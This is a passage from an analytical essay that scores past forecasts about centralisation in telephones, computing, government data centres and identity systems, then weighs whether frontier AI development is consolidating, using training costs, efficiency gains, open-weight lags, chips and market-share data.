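An A1 system must run in two distant data centres at once. Work on duplicates for 13 important systems was due to begin in October 2026 and finish by mid-2027. The South Korean government will first copy the data of 121 other systems at the Daejeon centre to a centre in Gongju, and add servers to run them by 2028. It plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030 and is moving 50 systems to commercial clouds in 2026.

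NIRS also lost its status as an agency that the government judges mainly on performance and efficiency. In September, 최 (2026) reported in *국정자원, '책임운영기관' 지정 10년 만에 해제…"성과·효율 대신 안전 강화"* that the aim was to put safety first.

In October 2026, 20 of the South Korean police's 25 most important systems still had no disaster recovery, mostly because of a lack of budget. The 20 include the system that sends out missing-person alerts. These figures, which the police gave to a member of parliament, were reported by 김 (2026) in *'국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*. The police plan to finish disaster recovery for their traffic system, which is graded A1, in December 2030.

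### The cost of failing together

Arguments from scale usually include the cost of running a system but leave out the cost of correlated failure, in which one cause stops many services at once. Suppose a government has 700 services, and each data centre has a 1% chance a year of a disaster that stops everything inside it.

| | One site | Ten independent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Services at each site | 700 | 70 |
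| Services stopped in an average year | 7 | 7 |
| Chance of at least one disaster a year | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that all 700 stop in the same year | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

Splitting the services across ten sites makes disasters more frequent and much smaller, but it doesn't reduce the average number of services that stop. A government that cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer ten sites, and it might prefer one if a large centre could afford better fire protection. If that protection cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the average would fall from 7 services to 3.5.

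But harm tends to grow faster than the number of services lost. When one office's system fails, staff can use email, borrow machines or call in engineers from elsewhere. In Daejeon, email also failed, and every ministry needed engineers in the same weeks. If harm rises with the square of the number of services that stop together, the expected harm from the single site is about nine times that from the ten sites.

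The same logic applies to backups. If a second site holds a copy of the data and the two sites' risks are independent, the chance of losing both in a year is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If one disaster in ten strikes both sites, perhaps because they share a contractor or a faulty software update, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. For the 237 Korean systems with both copies in one room, the second copy gave no protection against a fire there.

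A proper second site is expensive. The Korean committee budgeted 212 billion won for the 13 full duplicates, about 16 billion each, and 94 billion for copying the data of the other 121 systems, about 0.8 billion each. The total of 306 billion is close to the auditors' estimate of what the fire cost, so it would be wasteful to give every system a full duplicate. The committee wants the expense weighed in each case against the damage a delay would cause.

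The extra expense also reduces the saving from having one operator instead of two. In Joskow's simple cost function, one operator saves the fixed cost F by avoiding a second network. If it needs a complete duplicate for safety, it spends F after all, and its total cost is the same as that of two separate operators. The duplicate protects every service, whereas two separate operators without backups would each lose everything in a disaster. Some of the saving also remains, because software needs writing only once. A government that compares one unprotected site with many small ones overstates the saving from merging.

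Moving to commercial clouds spreads some of the risk, but several agencies may end up with the same provider, and an outage there would affect them all.

### Closing American data centres

In 2010 the US budget office told agencies to close data centres, and it later set a goal of saving $3 billion by the end of 2015. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2016 that agencies had closed more than 3,000 centres and saved or avoided about $2.8 billion in costs between 2011 and 2015.

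The savings came to about $560 million a year, under 1% of what the government spent on computing. The GAO added up the savings that agencies reported and didn't measure them itself. An earlier audit had found that six agencies had closed up to 67 centres but reported little or no saving, partly because they didn't know what the centres had cost to run. The number of closures is also less impressive than it sounds, because the budget office had widened its definition of a data centre to include small server rooms.

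The American savings came largely from switching off underused machines, and agencies still had thousands of centres after the closures. A government can therefore gain from merging very small facilities without the risk of putting everything in one building.

### Scoring the claims

| Claim | Deadline | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: detailed records systems work across the NHS | 2010 | The government dismantled the programme in 2011 | Failed |
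| England: central purchasing of records systems secures economies of scale | None; scored for 2011 | The department paid BT over four times what some other NHS bodies paid | Failed |
| South Korea: shared data centres make services cheaper | None | No audited comparison with ministries' own machine rooms | Not scored |
| South Korea: shared data centres keep services running more reliably | None; scored for 2025 | One fire stopped 709 systems, some for 95 days | Failed |
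| United States: closing data centres saves $3 billion | 2015 | Agencies reported about $2.8 billion by the deadline and passed $3 billion soon after | Held |

South Korea's reliability score is debatable. Ministries' own machine rooms could have caught fire too, and the shared centres ran mostly normally for twenty years. But a fire in one ministry's building wouldn't have stopped the post office, the procurement system and the police at once. Most of the damage came from missing backups, though, and NIRS could have kept backups without giving up shared centres.

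## When centralisation claims held and when they failed

Twenty of the forecasts about telephones, computing, the cloud, government files, identity and public services predicted either that something run by many bodies would be centralised or that centralising it would be worthwhile. Where a forecast had no deadline, the table gives the year used for scoring. Vail's two forecasts were each scored twice because the result changed when the law did, but the table counts each forecast once, using the later score.

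| Forecast | Made | Measure | Deadline | Score | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vail: one long-distance company | 1907–10 | AT&T's share | None; 1970, 1996 | Held because of law, then failed | Regulators and courts let in rivals with newer equipment |
| Vail: one local company in each place | 1907–10 | Companies a home can choose | None; 1970, 2026 | Held because of law, then held in part | Costly wires, then cable and mobile networks |
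| Greenberger: one or two firms dominate computer services | 1964 | Number of large suppliers | None; 2000 | Failed | Small computers |
| Irwin: data centres sell computing to the public | 1966 | Who bought it | 1976 | Held in part | Cost of terminals and telephone lines |
| Drucker: a typical large company owns no computer | 1967 | Computers owned | 1987 | Failed | Small computers |
| GE: in-house computers are rare | Late 1960s | Computers owned | About 1989 | Failed | Small computers |
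| Papadopoulos: about five global giants | 2006 | Share of cloud spending and of all computing | None; 2026 | Held in part | Scale and lock-in, but companies kept many machines |
| Carr: companies give up their own computers | 2008 | Workloads run by third parties | None; 2026 | Held in part | Worries about security and regulation |
| Gartner: 80% of enterprises close their data centres | 2018 | Workloads still in-house | 2025 | Failed | The same worries |
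| Oracle: 80% of enterprise workloads in the cloud | Late 2010s | Workloads in the cloud | 2025 | Failed | The same worries |
| Common belief: one databank holds federal files | 1960s | Whether agencies merged files | None; 2026 | Failed so far | Privacy politics, and matching without merging |
| Common belief: one body controls federal files | 1960s | Who sets the rules | None; 2026 | Held in part | A presidential order, limited by courts |
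| Home Office: nearly everyone has an identity card | 2008 | Cards issued | 2017 | Failed | An election |
| Indian authority: Aadhaar is the single source of identity verification | 2010 | Other documents in use | None; 2026 | Held in part | Legal requirements, limited by a court |
| Kant: thumbprints replace bank cards | 2017 | Cards in use | 2020 | Failed | People kept other ways to pay |
| Industry: Passport is the web's standard sign-in | About 2001 | Major sites using it | None; 2006 | Failed | Sites did not want to depend on Microsoft |
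| England: common records systems across the NHS | 2002 | Trusts with a working system | 2010 | Failed | Hospitals' differing needs |
| England: central purchasing saves money | 2002 | Price per site | None; 2011 | Failed | Installation costs and too few suppliers |
| South Korea: shared data centres are more reliable | 2005 | Size of outages | None; 2025 | Failed | One fire and missing backups |
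| United States: closing data centres saves $3 billion | Early 2010s | Reported savings | 2015 | Held | Agencies switched off underused machines |

Of the 20 forecasts, one held, six held in part and 13 failed. Only eight are centralisation claims in the strict sense of predicting one or a few operators. They are Vail's two, Greenberger's, Papadopoulos's, the two about federal files, the one about Aadhaar and the one about Passport. Of these eight, four held in part and four failed.

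### What separates the successes from the failures

Newer and smaller technology explains four of the 13 failures. Small computers proved Greenberger, Drucker and GE wrong, and microwave towers gave AT&T's rivals a cheap way into long distance. All four forecasts depended on the largest operator keeping the cost advantage it had with the equipment then on sale. The other nine failed without any such change, so a forecast can fail even when the cost curve is stable.

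Small machines also spread because departments could buy them without top managers' approval, a reason that has little to do with cost per calculation. King's 1983 review, *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, points out that a mainframe was so expensive that top managers had to approve the purchase, which gave them a chance to insist on sharing. By 1980 a small system with a disk drive and a printer cost less than $6,000, and a department could buy one from its own budget. King describes a printer manufacturer whose managers were debating whether to spend $300,000 on central equipment when they discovered that departments had spent more than $1 million on small computers in the previous year without telling the data-processing staff. One military organisation got round a ban by buying diagnostic equipment, taking out the microprocessors and throwing the rest away.

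King did not think that these purchases saved money. A university's finance office left the campus computer centre, bought a minicomputer and hired ten people to run it. Three years later it had two minicomputers, a third on order and 40 staff, and the computer centre had also grown. So the advocates of central computing may have been right that it was cheaper but wrong that organisations would choose it. King's evidence is thin, since he relied on anecdotes, found little research on what computing cost, and called his history of computing departments a hypothetical synthesis.

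King concluded that economic arguments were often "merely weapons" in disputes about control, and that organisations could swing back and forth between central and local computing. Some departments bought incompatible equipment so that nobody could absorb them later. Denmark's local governments set up a joint computing service, Kommunedata, which served all 276 municipalities and counties, but King reports that members of such bodies are soon tempted to leave and build their own. The table shows the same concern for control wherever websites, hospitals or companies declined a shared system that was supposed to suit them.

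The best guide to a forecast's score is whether users could refuse the central system. In at least nine of the 13 failures, the intended users could keep what they had or go elsewhere. Of the seven forecasts that held at least in part, five involved users with few alternatives: local telephone customers, companies already in the cloud, Indians who need a number to claim benefits, and, in two cases, federal agencies under orders from the White House or its budget office. Knowing the result makes it easier to see who was free to refuse, so this pattern needs testing on forecasts that are still open.

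Laws could keep users captive for decades, but those laws could also change, as they did for long-distance calls and British identity cards. The competitive pressure that Dafoe describes was weak in the government cases, because citizens can't switch to another ministry when theirs runs an expensive computer system.

Naming a date did not make a forecast more accurate. Seven of the nine forecasts with deadlines failed, compared with six of the 11 without, a difference small enough to be chance. A deadline mostly makes failure easier to establish, since an undated forecast could still come true later. Forecasts that allowed for more operators were more accurate. Papadopoulos's forecast of five giant operators was closer to the truth than Greenberger's of one or two. The only outright success was the narrowest forecast, a savings target a few years away, set by an office that could tell agencies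 to close the buildings.

### Wu's cycle

Vail's forecast of a single long-distance company held in 1970 but not in 1996. Tim Wu, an American law professor, argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that information industries regularly alternate between open and closed. The extracts in *Notes from The Master Switch* describe a technology that begins as a hobby, becomes an industry and ends up controlled by a single company or cartel. Inventors eventually break the closed industry open, and the sequence starts again. Wu calls this the Cycle and writes that the move from open to closed is "so common as to seem inevitable".

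In *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo compared the Cycle with the histories of telephones, broadcasting, film and computers, and concluded that it was one of many possible patterns. They object that the meaning of "open" changes. In the early 1900s, an open telephone industry meant one with competing local networks. After the 1984 break-up, it meant one with competing long-distance companies that used local networks that were still monopolies.

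They also doubt that ambitious businessmen such as Vail drive the closing. When the government took over the telephones in 1918, the Post Office told rival companies to negotiate mergers and approved 34. Most people expected the postmaster general to dismiss Vail, who kept his job by promising to do as he was told.

The merger of AOL and Time Warner in 2000, which joined the largest dial-up internet provider to a cable and film company, is also hard to explain with the Cycle. Many observers expected the combined firm to dominate, but it destroyed about $200 billion of shareholder value. Wu attributes the failure to the openness of the Internet. Decherney and colleagues think it more likely that broadband made AOL redundant, because cable and telephone companies could now connect customers to the Internet themselves. If so, this was another case where newer technology prevented a predicted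 dominance.

Economists have proposed cycles that run in the opposite direction. George Stigler argued that firms in a young industry have to make their own supplies, that specialist suppliers appear as the market grows, and that firms take the work back when it declines. American cable television has followed the first part of that path. Companies that also ran cable systems owned half of all cable channels in 1990 but only 6% in 2009. Steven Klepper found that carmakers did more of their own work as their industry matured, while six other industries showed no consistent pattern. These theories concern how much of the work each firm does for itself, not how many firms compete, but Wu's account often treats the two together.

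The sociologist Paul Starr, reviewing the book in The American Prospect (2011), complains that Wu never identifies what causes the Cycle and draws only on the twentieth-century United States. Wu blames the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff for the slow arrival of FM radio. Starr replies that Australia, where Sarnoff had no such influence, began FM broadcasts in 1947, gave them up in 1961 for lack of listeners and tried again in 1975. He also argues that rules can matter more than the number of operators. The early American Post Office was a monopoly, but it helped free expression because Congress made it carry newspapers cheaply whatever their politics.

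Wu's Cycle is almost impossible to score because it has no stated length or trigger, so a concentrated industry and a competitive one both fit some stage of it. Telephones and computing match it loosely, but federal files, which agencies kept separate for decades, do not. Starr called the Cycle a recipe for fatalism, although Wu wanted his readers to campaign for rules that would keep the Internet open.

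### The opposite forecast

If centralisation forecasts failed because technology tends to disperse power, forecasts of dispersal should have done well. The 1990s produced two famous ones. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in protest at a new American telecommunications law. He told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He thought the "guard posts" that China, France and other countries were putting up would work only for a short time.

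In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, claimed that the digital age was inevitable. A database of early predictions kept by Elon University quotes his view that, "like a force of nature", it could not be stopped. He listed "decentralizing" first among its qualities. According to Elon University, he was convinced that by 2005 Americans would spend more hours on the Internet than watching network television, and he expected media barons to struggle to keep their "centralized empires".

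Goldsmith and Wu (2006), in *Who Controls the Internet?*, argued that governments had since repeatedly reasserted themselves, mainly by putting pressure on companies within their reach. After a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from Nazi material, the company removed it for everyone. Movius (2007) agreed with the main argument but noted that Yahoo had not used the blocking technology the judge had in mind, so the case is weak evidence that the Internet had become a tool for enforcing borders. She also thought that Goldsmith and Wu had picked an easy target in Barlow, whose views were more extreme than the wider debate, and had given too little weight to the people who evade China's controls. The telephone historian Milton Mueller was more critical, and in the title of his review, *The New Cyber-Conservatism* (2006), he accused the book of "premature triumphalism" about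 the nation state.

Barlow still stood by his declaration twenty years later. Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) suggests that copyright was his strongest example. Courts shut down the music-sharing service Napster, but people kept sharing files, which is a real but narrow exception to government control.

Negroponte's forecast that Americans would spend more time online than watching network television by 2005 failed. In October 2000, halfway to the deadline, Prospect's *Media madness* (2000) reported that Americans watched television for three hours a day and spent 20 minutes online. This was a harder test than his forecast set, because the article counted all television and not only the networks. Even so, in 2005 Americans still spent far more time watching broadcast television than online, and his forecast came true only in the following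 decade.

Negroponte's forecasts about ownership did a little better. According to Elon University, he predicted that a "cottage industry" of information and entertainment providers was likely, and there are now millions of independent video makers, podcasters and newsletter writers. But most of them reach their audiences through a few very large platforms. Google handles about nine in ten web searches worldwide, and in August 2024 an American judge ruled that it had maintained its search monopoly illegally. Concentration is not complete, though. In November 2025 another judge rejected the government's claim that Meta had a monopoly in social networking, partly because of competition from TikTok and YouTube. The old broadcasters lost much of their power, as Negroponte expected, but a good deal of it went to larger companies.

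| Forecast | Deadline | What had happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow: governments cannot enforce their laws online | None; scored for 2026 | They do so through companies, with some evasion | Failed |
| Negroponte: more hours online than watching network television | 2005 | Television was still far ahead | Failed |
| Negroponte: media barons lose their centralised empires | None; scored for 2026 | Broadcasters declined and a few platforms grew | Held in part |
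| Negroponte: a cottage industry of providers | None; scored for 2026 | Millions of providers depend on a few platforms | Held in part |

None of the four held outright, so the record of centralisation claims doesn't show a general tendency towards dispersal. Forecasters on both sides had trouble predicting who would be in control. Barlow and Negroponte were right that publishing would spread to anyone with a computer, but they expected control to spread with it.

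### The share that held

Of the 20 forecasts, one (5%) held outright and seven (35%) held at least in part. With so few cases, either figure could be far from the underlying rate. An exact 95% interval excludes any rate that would produce a result at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time.

None of the eight strict centralisation claims held outright. If each had an independent chance p of holding, the chance that none would hold is (1 − p)⁸. That drops to 2.5% when p is about 37%, so the interval for p runs from zero to 37%.

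| Count | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strict claims that held outright | 0 of 8 | 0% to 37% |
| Strict claims that held at least in part | 4 of 8 | 16% to 84% |
| All forecasts that held outright | 1 of 20 | 0.1% to 25% |
| All forecasts that held at least in part | 7 of 20 | 15% to 59% |
| All forecasts that held outright, with Vail's scored for 1970 | 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, and many of their outcomes shared a cause. The arrival of small computers decided three of the four computing forecasts, and reluctance to move workloads decided three of the four cloud forecasts. Statisticians allow for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of forecasts in a case and r is how strongly results within a case resemble one another.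 With 20 forecasts in six cases, m is about 3.3. If r is 0.5, which is a guess, the 20 forecasts are equivalent to about nine independent ones. If three of those nine held at least in part, the interval would be 7% to 70%.

The intervals also don't account for how the cases were chosen. People remember and write about centralisation when it is disputed or goes wrong, and overlook cases like a town that has had one water company for 150 years. A sample drawn from the early electricity distributors and railways in Joskow's survey, where price wars often left one survivor, would contain more successes. Three forecasts that held are also missing from the main table because they did not predict centralisation: Greenberger's about the spread of online services, the British ministers' about passports with chips, and *Look* magazine's about agencies linking their files. Adding them, along with the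 failed forecast for Verify, would raise the share that held outright to four in 24, or 17%.

Some of the scores could reasonably have gone the other way. The narrower reading of Papadopoulos's forecast alone would double the share that held outright, from 5% to 10%. No formula can correct for biased case selection or disputed verdicts, so the percentages are only a rough starting point for judging a new claim. Whether the intended users could refuse the technology probably matters more to that judgement than the difference between 5% and 17%.

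## Whether AI development is consolidating

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the most capable AI models on the market. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, came from Chinese companies and were some months behind. Some forecasters expect cost and scale to leave one or two developers in control of models at or near the highest capability. Others expect powerful models to become so cheap to make that no company or government can keep them to itself.

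### The case for consolidation

AI developers have the kind of costs that Joskow describes for natural monopolies. A developer pays once to train a model and can then run copies of it for any number of customers. Training costs rose steeply for years. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025.

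The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek applied the idea to models like those behind ChatGPT. They thought the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, but expected intense competition among less capable ones.

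A growing market usually weakens a natural monopoly, but the economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a market can stay concentrated as it grows if firms compete by spending on quality, because each firm then spends more. If a developer must spend a quarter of the market's revenue on research to keep up with the leaders, the market can support at most four developers, whether it is worth $40 billion or $400 billion a year. Sutton's argument predicts a few firms rather than one, and it is probably the strongest economic reason to expect frontier AI to stay concentrated.

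Developers need scarce chips. Marciniak notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) that a company with a global cloud platform can reserve processors for itself, spread its costs over many services and build its own model into software that people already use. A newcomer may have to rent computing power from the company it is competing with.

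AI research may add a feedback loop that had no close equivalent in the telephone industry. Before selling its best model to anybody, a developer can spend months using it to help design the next one. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That figure is only a rough guide because it relies on ratings by the company's own models. If better models lead to faster research, a small lead could grow into a large one.

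Customers may be slow to leave, too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a company that builds its product on one developer's model. As its staff learn how that model behaves and where it fails, adapting it further becomes cheaper. A rival model then has to be noticeably better or cheaper for the company to switch.

### The case for dispersal

The cost of reaching any given level of capability has been falling fast. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year a developer needs about a sixth as much computation for the same result. At that rate, matching a model that cost $600 million to train would cost about $100 million a year later and $17 million after two years.

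Grogan's best example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. It matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, for a reported cost of under $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out earlier experiments, salaries and buying chips. It can fairly be compared with estimates for other single runs, but a newcomer would have to pay for much more.

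A follower can save more through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. An American official told Reuters that the US government saw this as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation alone can't put a follower in the lead, because once it has caught up it has no stronger model to copy.

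Open weights let people build on a model without its developer's permission. Xu and colleagues report that by August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, though many of these may have hardly any users.

The supply of open weights depends on companies' strategies, which change. Meta released the weights of its Llama models until 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, added two open-weight models to its range in August 2025, though it kept its best models closed. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, a developer that expects to lose a customer anyway gains by being fully open and charging a high fee while it can, while one that hopes to keep the customer has a reason to hold information back, because openness would also help the customer move to a rival.

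Customers might also avoid depending on any one model. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that sends each question to whichever of many models is likely to answer it best, so that a small specialist model could find customers without matching the leading models at everything. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which builds such software. They concede that most people currently prefer a single model for all their questions because it is easier.

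Grogan thinks open-weight models give governments more power, because a state that runs a model on its own machines doesn't depend on a supplier that could withdraw it. On that view, the spread of model weights could leave each government in firm control of its own AI, even if nobody controlled AI worldwide.

### The race between cost and efficiency

Efficiency gains help followers copy last year's model, but the leader can use them too. Grogan cites research that found spending on frontier training runs multiplying by about 2.4 each year. If a leader keeps up that pace while efficiency improves sixfold a year, its effective compute, meaning the computation it would have needed with the original methods, multiplies by 14.4 each year (2.4 × 6).

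| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Leader's spending on its new run | Leader's effective compute (original run = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 million | $600 million | 1 |
| 1 | $100 million | $1.4 billion | 14 |
| 2 | $17 million | $3.5 billion | 207 |

Now suppose a follower uses the same methods but always spends a sixth as much as the leader. It is behind by the time the leader takes to grow sixfold:

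ln 6 ÷ ln 14.4 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

The lag stays at 8 months no matter how cheap the original model becomes. If the follower also learns of each new method six months late, the lag rises to about 12 months. If the follower's budget stays at $100 million while the leader's grows, the follower starts 8 months behind and falls about 4 months further behind each year.

The leader may also gain more from new methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A follower with a small budget could learn of the technique immediately and still gain little from it.

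Cheaper training can spread old capabilities to everybody while the leaders stay ahead. How much the lag matters depends on the work. A company that wants to summarise contracts can use last year's model, but one that needs to find flaws in its software before attackers do might not want to wait 8 months.

### How much compute the leaders use

The calculation above assumes that leaders must spend far more on each new training run. Recent figures from Anthropic cast doubt on that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal company data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

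Renting enough computing for 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million, which many companies and governments could afford. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip that went on sale in 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days, and each chip-hour costs around $2.

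According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan explained that better algorithms had contributed so much that the size of a training run had become a poor guide to what a model could do. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it put no limit on its pace. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments and for producing training data.

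Results from OpenAI's models support the point about size. Developers first train a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures its prediction error. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. According to 机器之心, GPT-4.5 had a considerably lower pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902). But o3 scored higher, 149 against 137, on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference in scores came largely from reinforcement learning.

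The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without making the statement false. He guessed that a Fable model had needed about three times that many. backslashN noted that the limit included reinforcement learning, so the figure is not low simply because it leaves out that part of training.

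Kaplan's disclosure supports both sides of the argument about consolidation. If $140 million is enough for a model near the frontier, the cost of the final training run doesn't keep newcomers out. However, Anthropic gets its efficiency from methods it mostly keeps secret, and a rival with the same money but worse methods would get a weaker model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that he can't see their data.

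The barrier may therefore be knowledge more than money, and knowledge spreads because researchers change jobs and some companies publish what they learn. Grogan notes that DeepSeek published its main efficiency methods, including a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at each step.

### Whether Anthropic is pulling away

The independent evaluator METR looked for a feedback loop between better models and faster research at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

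METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up in AI development, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

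The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to speed up. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

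The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing comment thread. The blogger observed that OpenAI's benchmark scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed a similar acceleration in late 2025. Each company may have made a one-time gain from the same new kind of training, with Anthropic's coming a year later.

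Which explanation is right matters a great deal for consolidation. If Anthropic kept improving at 1.9 times the old rate while a rival stayed at the old rate, Anthropic's lead would grow each year by nearly 11 months of progress at the old rate. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has caught up with a change that OpenAI had already made, and its advantage won't keep growing.

The latest scores don't show any company pulling far ahead. 机器之心 gives AECI scores of 179.4 for Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones. The company behind Astra also seems to be speeding up. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, although its benchmark scores had not accelerated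 as much.

### Chips and data centres

Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI industry. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest features on the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips. The forecast of a single operator has largely come true here, mainly because the machines are so hard to build.

Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua. About 93% of it came from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue, a share that companies can seldom keep unless their customers have few alternatives. Nvidia's customers do have some, since Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Anthropic trains models on both companies' chips as well as on Nvidia's.

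The largest data centres are mostly American. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less efficient. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, so the concentration is partly a result of law. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 but isn't one of the three leading developers, which suggests that a lot of computing power isn't enough on its own to make a company a leader.

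The cloud companies that own many of the other big sites also invest in the leading developers. By Grogan's account, Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, and Microsoft put about $13 billion into OpenAI. The developers paid much of that money back to the investors for computing. Grogan argues that this arrangement rewarded high spending on training, because the spending raised both the investor's cloud revenue and the value of its stake. He concludes that costs were less of a barrier to entry than they appeared.

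A financial crash could also consolidate the industry. Marciniak compares AI investment with the American telecommunications boom, when capital spending by listed carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller firms failed. He notes that much of today's AI investment comes from very profitable companies, which can survive a mistake better than the indebted telecom newcomers could. If investment collapsed, the biggest firms would probably be the ones left.

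### Frontier developers and the open-weight lag

The number of leading developers has risen since 2023. For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other company had a clearly equal model. In late 2026 three companies were close together at the top, and others, including Meta and SpaceX, were still trying to catch up.

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by how long the best one takes to match a score first reached by the best closed model. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in November 2024. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The methods differ, so the lag may have shrunk less than these estimates suggest.

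The capability gap behind a given lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 on AECI in August 2026 and 186.3 in November, a gain of 3.5 points a month. At that rate, a three-month lag equals more than 10 points. If the leaders double their pace, an open-weight developer that stays three months behind will be twice as many points behind.

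Comparisons of released models also understate the leaders' advantage. By the same account, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 in September 2026, and by early December it had not released anything as good. The company was therefore at least two months ahead of its customers, and further ahead of anyone using open weights.

### Users and revenue

The market for consumer chatbots has become less concentrated, though one company still leads it easily. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT received about 87% of visits to chatbot websites in January 2025 and about 65% a year later, while Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to 21%. The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from around 7,500 to around 4,700, still far above the 1,800 that marks high concentration. These figures leave out phone apps and chatbots built into other products.

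Companies that pay to build on AI models have changed suppliers much more readily. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated their spending by developer:

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

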